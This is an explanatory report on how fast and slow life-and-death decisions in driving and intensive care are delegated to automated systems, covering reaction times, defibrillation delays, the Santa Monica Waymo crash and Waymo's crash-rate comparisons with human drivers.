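# Delegating life-and-death decisions to AI in driving and healthcare

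## What makes a life-and-death decision fast or slow?

Drivers and clinicians make decisions that can determine whether, or when, another person dies. Machines now make some of these decisions and influence others. Driverless taxis brake for pedestrians, defibrillators shock hearts out of lethal rhythms, and hospital software estimates which patients are about to get worse. "AI" here means systems that learn their behaviour from data. It also includes older devices that follow fixed, hand-written rules if they make the same kind of decision, because the origin of the rule matters little to the patient or pedestrian.

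Suppose a driver is passing a row of parked cars at 50 km/h when a child runs out 14 metres ahead. The car covers that distance in about one second. The driver sees movement, recognises a child and brakes, with nobody to consult. Now suppose a woman in intensive care has spent nine days on a ventilator after a cardiac arrest starved her brain of oxygen. Her doctors think she will probably never wake, and if they stop the ventilator she will almost certainly die. They can spend a week repeating the scan, calling in a neurologist and asking her daughter what she would have wanted, and they may still disagree.

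### The time budget

The *time budget* of a decision is the time between the first sign that someone has to decide and the last moment when acting can still change the outcome. The driver has about a second and the doctors have days. Reaction time is the part of the budget that passes before anyone acts. A driver who has one second and needs 0.85 seconds to reach the brake has 0.15 seconds left for braking.

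*Driver reaction times to familiar but unexpected events* (Coley, Wesley and colleagues, 2008) breaks a driver's reaction into four steps: detecting that something is there, judging what it is, choosing whether to brake, steer or do nothing, and acting. The same steps apply in intensive care. The team detects that the patient is not waking, judges her chances, chooses whether to continue or stop treatment, and acts. All four steps take a driver one second in total, whereas the intensive care team spends nearly all of its time judging and choosing.

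Choosing takes longer when there are more options. Coley and colleagues cite Hick's law, T = b log₂(n + 1), where T is the time to decide, n is the number of options and b is a constant measured by experiment. One option takes b, three take 2b and seven take 3b. Their driving-simulator results are consistent with this. Drivers braked after 0.85 seconds on average when a car or pedestrian emerged into their path, but after 1.53 seconds when a motorway gantry collapsed, an event for which few people have a ready response. They took 3.52 seconds on average to brake for a stationary vehicle far ahead, though not necessarily because they thought slowly, since the vehicle did not yet look like a hazard at that distance.

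Any time budget is hard to measure because it is hard to know when to start the clock. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) notes that real traffic conflicts often have no clear onset, and that drivers often slow down before anything has happened. It describes a proposal to start the clock when evidence appears that contradicts what the road user expected. Hospitals have a similar problem. *Operational Ethics in the Cardiovascular Intensive Care Unit* (Vicent, Salguero-Bodes and colleagues, 2026) observes that preparing a machine to take over the work of the heart and lungs can commit a team to using it before anyone has recognised that there is an ethical decision to make.

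### From one second to several days

Cardiac arrest provides some of the clearest measurements of how delay affects survival. *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination* (Stieglis, Verkaik et al., 2024) covers 3,723 people in the Netherlands whose collapse outside hospital was witnessed and who had ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart pumps almost no blood. Each extra minute between the emergency call and the first shock was associated with a 6% relative reduction in the chance of leaving hospital alive. If that ratio holds for every minute, a ten-minute delay leaves a patient with about 54% of the original chance (0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54).

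The study is observational, and patients who waited longer may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. But the shock also ended the fibrillation less often after a delay, in 75% of patients who waited more than sixteen minutes compared with 93% of those who received it within six. This makes it harder to attribute the whole pattern to differences between patients.

The target is tighter inside hospitals. *Factors associated with delayed defibrillation in cardiopulmonary resuscitation* cites a recommendation to shock the patient within two minutes of recognising cardiac arrest. *Automated external cardioversion defibrillation monitoring in cardiac arrest* reports that hospitals missed the two-minute target in more than 30% of cases in a US registry.

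The table compares these figures with those for driving, including the averages for ordinary conditions from *Event-Based Safety Indicator Analysis of a Surround View Monitoring (SVM)-Based Pedestrian Detection*. The last three rows give orders of magnitude rather than measurements because the time available varies so much from patient to patient. Triage means sorting patients by urgency when staff cannot treat everyone at once. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Life-sustaining treatment, such as ventilation, is treatment without which doctors expect the patient to die.

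| Decision | Time scale | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Braking for a car or pedestrian that suddenly emerges | About a second | Drivers in a simulator took 0.85 s on average to brake (Coley and colleagues) |
| Braking under ordinary conditions | One to three seconds | Drivers take 1.25–1.5 s on average to react; road designers allow 2.5 s (*Event-Based Safety Indicator Analysis*) |
| Defibrillation in hospital | Two to three minutes | 38% of patients survive if staff shock them within three minutes, 21% if later (*Automated external cardioversion defibrillation monitoring*) |
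| Defibrillation outside hospital | Minutes | Survival falls by 6%, in relative terms, per minute (Stieglis and colleagues) |
| Emergency support in a cardiac intensive care unit | Minutes | Clinicians must often act within minutes (Vicent and colleagues) |
| Triage | Minutes | Order of magnitude |
| Starting treatment for sepsis | Hours | Order of magnitude |
| Withdrawing life-sustaining treatment | Days | Order of magnitude |

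Having little time to decide changes what counts as a good decision. *Why algorithmic speed can be more important than algorithmic accuracy* (2022) argues that for some diseases a fast, less accurate decision does more good than a slow, more accurate one, and that doctors may then be justified in relying on an AI that makes more mistakes than they do.

An example with invented accuracy rates and the Dutch figure of 6% per minute shows how this can happen. Suppose a machine recognises a rhythm that needs a shock 90% of the time and acts at once, while a person gets it right 99% of the time but takes three minutes longer. After the loss from delay, the person scores 0.99 × 0.94³, or about 0.82, so the machine does better. The person does better only if the extra delay is less than about a minute and a half. This calculation leaves out the harm of shocking people who did not need it. It also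 has almost no relevance to the woman on the ventilator, who loses nothing if her doctors think for three more minutes.

### What differs besides speed

More time to decide usually brings more information, but it may not bring enough. The driver knows almost nothing about the child and does not need to know more. The doctors have nine days of scans and test results and still cannot say for certain whether their patient will wake. Vicent and colleagues list an uncertain neurological prognosis among the ordinary difficulties of cardiac intensive care, so doctors face this problem in real cases too.

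The decisions also differ in how easily they can be undone. Braking for a shadow usually causes only a jolt, though a car behind may run into the back. Swerving into another lane is harder to undo. At the bedside, continuing ventilation seems the safer choice because the team can still stop tomorrow, whereas stopping is final. But Vicent and colleagues report that once a team has started advanced support, withdrawing it becomes psychologically and organisationally harder, even when the patient cannot recover. They recommend time-limited trials, which set a date for a decision that would otherwise have none. Before starting, the team agrees on a goal, a period and the conditions for stopping.

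Nobody can ask the child anything, and the woman on the ventilator cannot answer. But the woman may have left instructions, and her daughter can act as her *surrogate*, the person who decides for a patient who cannot. Doctors therefore have some evidence of her wishes, although it may be incomplete or out of date.

Driving and medical decisions also differ in what people disagree about. Competent drivers agree that they should brake for a child, but they may disagree about whether the object ahead is a child or a plastic bag, a factual question that better sensors can settle. Two competent doctors can agree on every fact about the ventilated patient, including her chance of waking with severe disability, and still disagree about whether that chance is worth weeks of invasive treatment. The answer depends on what she values, so more data will not resolve their disagreement. *Words to Describe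 What I'm Feeling* (2025) calls such decisions "high-subjectivity" and examines an AI agent that would speak for the patient in advance care planning, in which people record what treatment they would want. The paper describes research on such proxies as nascent.

These differences often go together with speed, but not always. An implantable defibrillator, for example, can involve both a fast and a slow decision. It detects a lethal heart rhythm and gives a shock within seconds, without anyone's approval. Whether to switch it off for a dying patient, so that it does not shock her in her last hours, is a slow decision about her wishes.

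### Slow decisions behind fast acts

Driving involves slow decisions too, such as how fast to go near a school. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off hours. Waymo reported minor injuries. According to The Washington Times (2026), the company said its car had slowed from 17 to 6 mph before impact, and that by its own model a human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at 14 mph.

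NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, opened a broader investigation into whether the car had shown appropriate caution given the school, the hour and the children nearby. Waymo's comparison, even if it is right, concerns only the response once the situation had arisen. It cannot show that 17 mph was a sensible approach speed. People at Waymo had months to consider that speed, whereas the child ran across the street in seconds.

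A *policy set in advance* is a rule or trained behaviour that people fix before the event and a machine carries out without anyone deciding again. When a driverless car brakes, engineers and managers, instead of a driver, have already decided how it should respond to a shape at the edge of the road, within limits that regulators allow. Their deliberation may be less explicit in a learned system, since the developers chose the training data and the tests but perhaps never considered this particular street.

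Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* concludes that manufacturers need decision rules for unavoidable harm well before driverless cars become common, even if such cases turn out to be rare. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) describes a self-driving ambulance that the philosopher Frances Kamm imagined in 1996. Before any patient was on board, its makers had to choose whether to program it always to reach the hospital as fast as possible, even if it would hit pedestrians on the way, or never to do so.

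Nyholm reports that the philosopher John Harris thinks society should settle how to handle life-and-death matters through slow and careful moral and legal deliberation. A driver with one second cannot deliberate, but a design team can take a year, publish its reasoning and correct it after a crash. However, the team has to decide without knowing the particular case. Nyholm stresses that designers work with probabilities and unknown degrees of harm, and that they are responsible for the results.

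Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) pressed the objection furthest, holding that a true dilemma between one life and another depends on the actual situation, so programmers cannot standardise the answer beforehand. A court can judge a driver's emergency decision afterwards in light of the circumstances, but nobody can readily turn that judgement into a general rule. The objection is serious for dilemmas between lives but much weaker for ordinary emergency braking, where the right response hardly varies with the details.

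Patients and clinicians also make some life-and-death decisions in advance. A patient may refuse resuscitation in writing, or a team may agree on a time-limited trial of treatment. In both cases, though, clinicians normally reassess the patient before they act, and they can notice that she has changed her mind or that her condition has changed.

### Partial and full replacement

In *partial replacement*, the machine advises, or acts while a person can still overrule it. In *full replacement*, the machine acts and no person reviews the individual decision before it takes effect. Defibrillators come in both forms, and their names are easy to confuse. *The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator* explains that an "automated" external defibrillator advises an operator to give the shock, whereas a fully "automatic" one delivers it without intervention.

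The engineering body SAE International publishes a scale of driving automation from 0 to 5. The medical equivalents below are rough analogies and not part of the standard.

| SAE level | Who drives | Nearest medical equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person; the car may warn or briefly brake | A bedside monitor that sounds an alarm |
| 1 | The person, with help on either steering or speed | A ventilator that holds one setting a clinician chose |
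| 2 | The car steers and controls speed while the person constantly watches the road | A ventilator that adjusts several settings while a clinician watches |
| 3 | The car, until it calls on the person in the driver's seat | An insulin pump that doses by itself and hands back control when its sensor fails |
| 4 | The car alone, within stated conditions | An implantable defibrillator, which treats only certain rhythms |
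| 5 | The car alone, on all roads and in all conditions | None |

The levels of driving automation classify sustained driving, not single decisions, so automatic emergency braking is Level 0 even though it brakes without the driver's approval. A driver can often override it by steering or accelerating, which in principle makes it a partial replacement, but hardly anyone could judge whether to override it in the fraction of a second available.

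The same doubt applies wherever time is short. Eno Center for Transportation's *Clarity for the Automated Vehicle Ethics Debate* points out that the time a person gets to take back control at Levels 2 and 3 is not well defined. In medicine, BMJ's *Could XAI harm patients in time-sensitive environments?* (2024) argues that doctors in urgent care often have no time to study an AI system's explanation of its output, and that errors in such explanations are hard to spot at a glance. A doctor who must accept or reject the output within a minute may have the authority to overrule it but no grounds for doing so. The team caring for the woman on the ventilator has time to check a machine's prognosis against the scans and ask a second specialist, so the machine's role can remain advisory in practice.

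The Ethics Commission wanted cars designed so that drivers would almost never need to take over abruptly and so that, in an emergency, the car would reach a "safe condition" without human help. A car can often do that by stopping. The nearest equivalent for the ventilated patient is to keep the ventilator running while people think, but continued ventilation is also a treatment she may not have wanted.

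## What can a driver or a machine do in the last second before a crash?

In an emergency, a car keeps going at its original speed until braking or steering takes effect. The distance it travels before then depends on how quickly the driver or the machine responds.

### How people respond

In 2000 the psychologist Marc Green proposed typical brake response times that engineers still use. He put them at 0.7 to 0.75 seconds for an event the driver expects, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but common event such as the car ahead braking, and 1.5 seconds for something that suddenly enters the road.

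Later research suggests that fixed figures like these are too simple, because people respond faster when a situation develops faster. Across experiments in which a car ahead braked, average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the time gap between the two cars explained 88% of that variation. Drivers took an average of 1.04 seconds to respond in one simulator study with a short gap and hard braking ahead, and 3.16 seconds in another with a gentler set-up.

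Researchers at Waymo turned this pattern into a formula. They used 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes in which the driver was sober, awake and looking ahead, recorded in a study that had fitted instruments to the cars of more than 3,000 Americans. For each one, they marked the first surprising sign of danger and the moment when the danger became unmistakable. The driver's response time is about 0.63 + 0.47R seconds, where R is the number of seconds between those two moments. A driver responds in about 0.63 seconds when the threat is obvious at once, and in about 1.6 seconds when the evidence builds up over two seconds. The fit is loose (a correlation of 0.55) and based on only 36 events.

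The researchers examined 60 crashes and near-crashes but left out five in which the driver did not respond at all and another 14 in which the driver looked away from the road at some point between the first sign of danger and the reaction. Looking away adds the rest of the glance to the response time, so a driver at 50 km/h who looks up one second late travels another 14 metres before responding. Drivers glance away less often and more briefly as a collision gets closer, but they adjust only modestly to the risk of following too closely.

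Banning phones would eliminate only some driver distraction. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who were not using a phone were more likely to be doing something else distracting. A driver who has left the driving to a machine may take even longer to respond.

Whether people brake or swerve depends on their speed and on whether there is room to swerve. Braking is more likely to work at low speed and steering at high speed, and drivers tend to swerve into the next lane if it is free, according to research reviewed in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026). The paper also describes a simulator experiment at the University of Leeds in which an oncoming car drifted into the participant's lane at one of three angles,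 with 21 or 22 drivers facing each. When the car cut across steeply, most drivers escaped towards the opposite lane. When it only edged in, they typically passed on the shoulder side. When it came straight at them, most crashed, although they had as much time as the others.

The Leeds researchers think that these drivers could not tell where the oncoming car would go next and so never found a safe way out. Schumann and colleagues built a computer model of a driver, and the model crashed in the same situation 82% of the time. When they let it consider ten times as many manoeuvres, it crashed 52% of the time. Although this result comes from a model rather than real drivers, it suggests that quicker planning would prevent some of these crashes but still leave many.

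### The automated driving cycle

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that do all the driving within stated conditions. It repeats a cycle of stages many times a second, and each stage takes time and can go wrong.

The cycle starts with sensing. Cameras record images, radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar measures distance with laser pulses. If a child steps out just after the beam of a lidar unit that spins ten times a second has passed, the unit can't measure her until its next turn, about a tenth of a second later, though another sensor may detect her sooner. None of these sensors can reliably detect a child completely hidden behind an SUV.

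Next the software groups the measurements into objects, classifies them and tracks them from one moment to the next. A single image may show where a child is, but estimating how fast she is running usually takes several. Waiting for more images reduces the risk of a false detection but increases the risk of a late response. The software then estimates where each object might go, and a child at the kerb may have several plausible paths. The planner compares possible manoeuvres and picks one, and the car's computers send the command to the brakes, which need a moment to build up force. By then the software is already repeating these steps with new measurements.

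Suppose, for illustration, that sensing, computing and the brakes each take a tenth of a second. At 17 mph (7.6 m/s), the car travels 2.3 metres before it slows. With an attentive driver who responds in 0.63 seconds, it travels 4.8 metres. Real delays vary. When Scanlon and colleagues simulated Waymo's system, they gave every module a delay longer than 95% of its normal delays. This is a cautious assumption, because the modules are unlikely to all be slow at once.

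Reacting quickly does not help if the system missed something at an earlier stage. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), a Waymo car in San Francisco pulled away and killed a cat that had been underneath it for several seconds, while a woman crouched beside the car trying to coax the cat out. Critics said that a human driver would have noticed that something was wrong. Fox News describes an earlier NHTSA investigation, closed in July 2025, into Waymo cars that hit gates, chains and parked cars.

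Planning can fail even when the sensors work. Thubron reports in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* that during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars treated dead traffic lights as four-way stops, which is the standard procedure, but groups of them got stuck at junctions.

Wrong information from a person can also cause the system to make a mistake. In Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles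 over school-bus violations.

### The stopping formula

The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v·t + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t is the delay before it starts to brake and a is how hard it brakes. The first term is the distance the car covers during the delay, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. The table assumes hard braking of 7.5 m/s² on a dry road.

| Speed | Braking distance alone | Total with a 0.3 s delay | Total with a 1 s delay |
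|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 3.0 m | 5.0 m | 9.7 m |
| 17 mph | 3.9 m | 6.1 m | 11.5 m |
| 25 mph | 8.3 m | 11.7 m | 19.5 m |
| 40 mph | 21.3 m | 26.7 m | 39.2 m |

Doubling a car's speed doubles the distance it travels before braking begins and quadruples the distance it travels while braking. At 15 mph, a driver with a one-second delay covers more than two thirds of the total stopping distance before touching the brake, compared with less than half at 40 mph. A faster response therefore shortens the stopping distance by a larger proportion at the low speeds people drive near schools.

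### The Santa Monica crash

The driverless Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 shows how much a fraction of a second can matter. The fullest official account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents. According to the report, the empty car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left onto 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing at the stop sign in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth and ran across the road between it and the large SUV in front.

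The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She had come from its left, so she had almost finished crossing in front of it.

Waymo reports that its car hit at under 6 mph, and its *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit at about 14 mph. If both brake at 7.5 m/s², the stopping formula gives a braking distance of 3.4 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph and 1.2 metres to slow from 17 to 14 mph. The Waymo therefore started braking about 2.1 metres earlier. A car travelling at 17 mph covers that distance in 0.28 seconds, so the Waymo's whole advantage over the modelled human was braking about 0.3 seconds sooner.

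At 15 mph, the same car would have needed 3.0 metres of braking to stop. The real car had 3.4 metres, and the slower car would have had more, because it would have covered less ground during the delay before braking. Under these assumptions, driving 2 mph slower would have avoided the collision.

A human driver would have had to go slower than that, at about 13 mph or less, to stop in time. If the Waymo took 0.3 seconds to start braking, the modelled human took about 0.6, and at 15 mph would still have hit the girl at roughly 10 mph. But a driver who already expected a child to run out might have reacted faster than the modelled one, and so could have stopped in time from a higher speed. These figures are estimates from three rounded speeds and an assumed braking rate.

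### How Waymo models an attentive driver

Waymo's post gives the 14 mph result but not the response time, braking rate or line of sight used to calculate it. Its description fits the NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict") model, which assumes a driver who is sober and always watching the danger. Scanlon and colleagues, all Waymo employees, describe the model in their paper and acknowledge that no such person exists.

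The simulation starts with the automated car's approach, including its speed, and gives control to the modelled human only when a conflict begins. A response-time formula like the one above then determines when that human reacts. When the human brakes, deceleration increases by 30 m/s² every second up to a maximum of 8.3 m/s², values taken from real crashes and near-crashes. The model also simulates swerves to the left and right, excluding any that would take the car off the road or into a fixed object.

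Scanlon and colleagues tested the model on 16 conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's system avoided 12 of the collisions and the modelled human avoided 10. They estimate that the system cut the risk of serious injury by 93% and the modelled human cut it by 84%. Sixteen simulated conflicts provide little evidence about how often a fleet crashes in real traffic, which takes millions of miles to measure.

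The result also depends on how quickly the modelled person responds. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) says that Waymo can make the test harder by shortening the response time, and that it uses a shorter time for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles. This makes the benchmark more demanding in cases like Santa Monica. An independent survey, *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), calls NIEON a pioneering model because it covers both braking and steering, but notes that Waymo has not fully described how it generates the path before the manoeuvre.

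The more serious objection is that a careful person driving past a school at drop-off time might have been going slower than 17 mph. NIEON cannot represent that person because it uses the speed of the car being evaluated. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the model tests only collision avoidance, which is the emergency response, and not conflict avoidance, which includes keeping to the speed limit and allowing for blocked views. Waymo left that distinction out of its public statement and presented the comparison as "a demonstration of the material safety benefit" of its system.

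Waymo's new Reference Driver model could in principle address the objection. Waymo (2026) says it can show how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether. Schumann and colleagues developed the underlying research model and tested it in three situations: a car braking ahead, an oncoming car drifting across, and a car failing to give way at a junction. None involved a pedestrian, let alone a child hidden by an SUV, so the model would need further testing before anyone relied on it for a street like this one.

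Regulators have the same difficulty defining a good driver. Under UN rules, an automated system should match a "competent and careful human driver", and the rules include two mathematical models of one. In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) question how competent and careful the modelled drivers are.

### What the investigators have found

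According to the NTSB, the crash happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, so the car's speed of 17 mph was well within the law. But a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier, which is 1.6 seconds of travel at 17 mph. The NTSB does not say how fast the car was going inside the slower zone. The higher limit did not make the child any less likely to run out, so the car could reasonably have kept to 15 mph until it had passed the queue.

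By September 2026 the NTSB had not determined a probable cause. NHTSA's investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles (*ODI Resume*, 2026). The agency said it would examine how Waymo's system is meant to behave around schools at drop-off and pick-up times, whether it keeps to posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. Neither agency has published a finding on whether the approach speed was appropriate.

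HotHardware's *Waymo Robotaxi Hits Child Near School, Triggering Federal Probe* reports that school districts in several states want Waymo to suspend service around the start and end of the school day. Waymo could also cap its cars' speed near schools at those hours. It could set either policy in advance, without needing its cars to react any faster.

### Automatic emergency braking

Most people will encounter a machine's emergency response in a car they are driving themselves. Automatic emergency braking activates when a crash is imminent and the driver has done too little to avoid it. A camera, a radar or both measure the distance to the object ahead and how quickly that distance is shrinking. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time to collision. When this falls below a threshold, the system typically warns the driver, then brakes if the danger continues.

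It is difficult to set the threshold for automatic braking. To avoid a stationary object by braking alone, a car has to start braking when the time to collision is at least v/2a, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. At 7.5 m/s², that is 0.9 seconds at 50 km/h and 1.9 seconds at 100 km/h. But at higher speeds, a driver can often still steer around the object when it is too late to stop. A system that brakes early enough to prevent every crash will therefore sometimes brake when the driver was about to change lanes. One that waits until the driver clearly can't avoid the crash may only reduce the force of the impact.

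False braking can also happen when the sensors or software mistake a shadow, a bridge or a metal plate for an obstacle. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Honda cars after 278 complaints of braking with nothing in the way. An unexpected stop on a fast road can cause a rear-end crash.

Even so, automatic braking cuts crashes into the back of another vehicle by about half, according to a 2025 estimate by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which US carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. The estimated reduction was 46% for cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for those from 2021 to 2023.

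The same research found a much smaller effect on crashes with people outside vehicles. Systems designed to detect pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others by about 9%. An earlier study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, put the reduction in pedestrian crashes at 27% but found no benefit on unlit roads at night. Both studies compare cars with and without the system on real roads, so other differences between the cars or their drivers may account for some of the effect.

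In 2024 NHTSA issued a rule requiring automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks from September 2029. Cars will have to avoid touching a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph, and to detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers in the United States, challenged the rule in a federal appeals court in January 2025. It had warned that cars would have to brake much earlier than drivers expect. That complaint has some basis, because a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 62 mph has to start braking about 51 metres away, 1.8 seconds before it would hit, when many drivers could still steer around it.

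## Do driverless cars injure and kill fewer people?

Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on similar city streets. It is less clear whether they kill fewer people, because fatal crashes are so rare that Waymo's fleet has had only a few in 271 million miles. Other operators publish too little data to calculate a comparable rate.

### How to compare a fleet with human drivers

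The comparison needs four numbers: the crashes and miles of the driverless fleet, and the crashes and miles of human drivers in the same places. The human figures give the *human benchmark*, the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. The main difficulty is counting the same things for both groups.

Waymo calculates its crash rate by dividing the crashes it reports to NHTSA, as every operator must, by its *rider-only miles*, those driven with nobody behind the wheel. The data on human drivers' crashes come from police records. For years operators had to report even a scrape, whereas a human driver who dents a bumper may not report it to anyone. Waymo therefore bases its headline figures on crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag. It counts these crashes regardless of who was at fault and whether the injured person was in the Waymo, in another vehicle or on foot. The Santa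 Monica collision meets the definition of an injury crash because it left the girl with minor injuries.

Police don't hear about every injury crash either. NHTSA estimates that they miss about 32%, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to correct for this. If it does so by dividing by 0.68, its benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles would be about 2.56 without the correction, and its advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The correction overstates Waymo's advantage if police miss a smaller share of injury crashes in its cities than they do nationally, but most of the gap would remain even if police recorded every crash.

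Human drivers also crash more often in dense city centres than on quiet streets. Waymo adjusts for this by weighting the human crash rate in each part of a city by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. It excludes freeways from both its own and the human crash rates because its cars have driven relatively few miles on them. It can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

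A comparison can also make driverless cars look worse than they are if it counts crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for driverless cars. Suppose two human drivers travel 100 miles each and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. A driverless car that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has done no worse, yet its crash rate looks twice as high when compared with one crash per 200 miles. Waymo avoids this by counting crashed vehicles for both driverless cars and human drivers. The choice makes a large difference, since in 2022 US police recorded 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

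### Waymo's record through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

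The first row depends on very few crashes. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or a death, and Waymo says they had 55 fewer, which leaves three. A count that small can differ a lot from the true average by chance. The usual 95% range for that average is 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

In an earlier edition of the figures, which covered about 171 million miles through December 2025, Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes than the benchmark, or 35 fewer, which also works out to three crashes. Waymo therefore added no confirmed serious crashes over the next 100 million miles, while the benchmark predicts about twenty. Some may be missing from the count, because Waymo needs a police report to confirm that an injury was serious and lists the case as "unknown" until it gets one. But if three such cases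 turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be about 90%.

There are many more crashes with injuries of any severity, about 182, which is enough to break them down by type. The middle columns show how many crashes a human fleet would have had over the same distance and how many Waymo had.

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
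| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes fell by only about half, and they now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. This is probably because a car has much more control over whether it hits the vehicle in front than over whether the driver behind hits it. Waymo's figures don't separate these two kinds of crash, but *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, does so for two-vehicle rear-end crashes over Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead twice, a rate 91% lower than for human drivers.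 Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, a rate 40% lower than for human drivers, but there were so few crashes that this smaller difference could be due to chance.

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found the same imbalance in crash reports from all US operators. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another driver hit them from behind. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one.

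Driverless cars could still be partly at fault for being hit from behind, if they brake so abruptly that the drivers behind can't stop. Jang saw no sign of this, because driverless cars were no more likely than others to be stationary when hit from behind. That is weak evidence, since a car can brake too sharply without having stopped. Teoh and colleagues calculated that, per mile, other drivers hit Waymo's cars no more often than they hit human-driven ones. This is more reassuring, because the rate should be higher for Waymo's cars if they regularly braked too abruptly for the drivers behind.

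Waymo's method has passed peer review. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, was published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 and covered 56.7 million miles through January 2025. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%), and no type of crash was significantly more common. The fleet has since driven nearly five times as far, and the intersection figure is still 96%. Waymo's own researchers produced both sets of results, so their agreement shows that the record has lasted but isn't independent confirmation.

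### What can anyone say about deaths?

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation concluded that driverless cars would have to travel hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to prove that they were no deadlier than human drivers.

The lowest figure is 275 million miles without a death. If people die at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than r, a fleet must drive enough miles without a death that the chance of doing so at rate r is only 5%. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/r. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that Kalra and Paddock got 275 million by using the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for r.

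Waymo has nearly driven that distance, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. The first was in San Francisco on 19 January 2025. According to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, an empty Waymo had stopped at a red light with another car behind it when an SUV ran into them at high speed. Six cars collided, one person died and five others were injured. Shaban, a reporter for NBC Bay Area, describes it as the first fatal US collision involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat. (The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a human operator on board.)

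The second death was in Tempe, Arizona, on 14 September 2025. Waymo told NHTSA that its car was slowing to turn right and giving way to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit its rear left corner and fell into the road, according to the report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Boing Boing's *waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in tempe arizona* (2025) reports that a car in the next lane then ran him over and its driver fled. In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

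By these accounts, another driver started each of the three crashes. The fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe are probably two of the three serious crashes in Waymo's figures. Waymo's rates for each city imply two serious crashes in San Francisco and one in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe.

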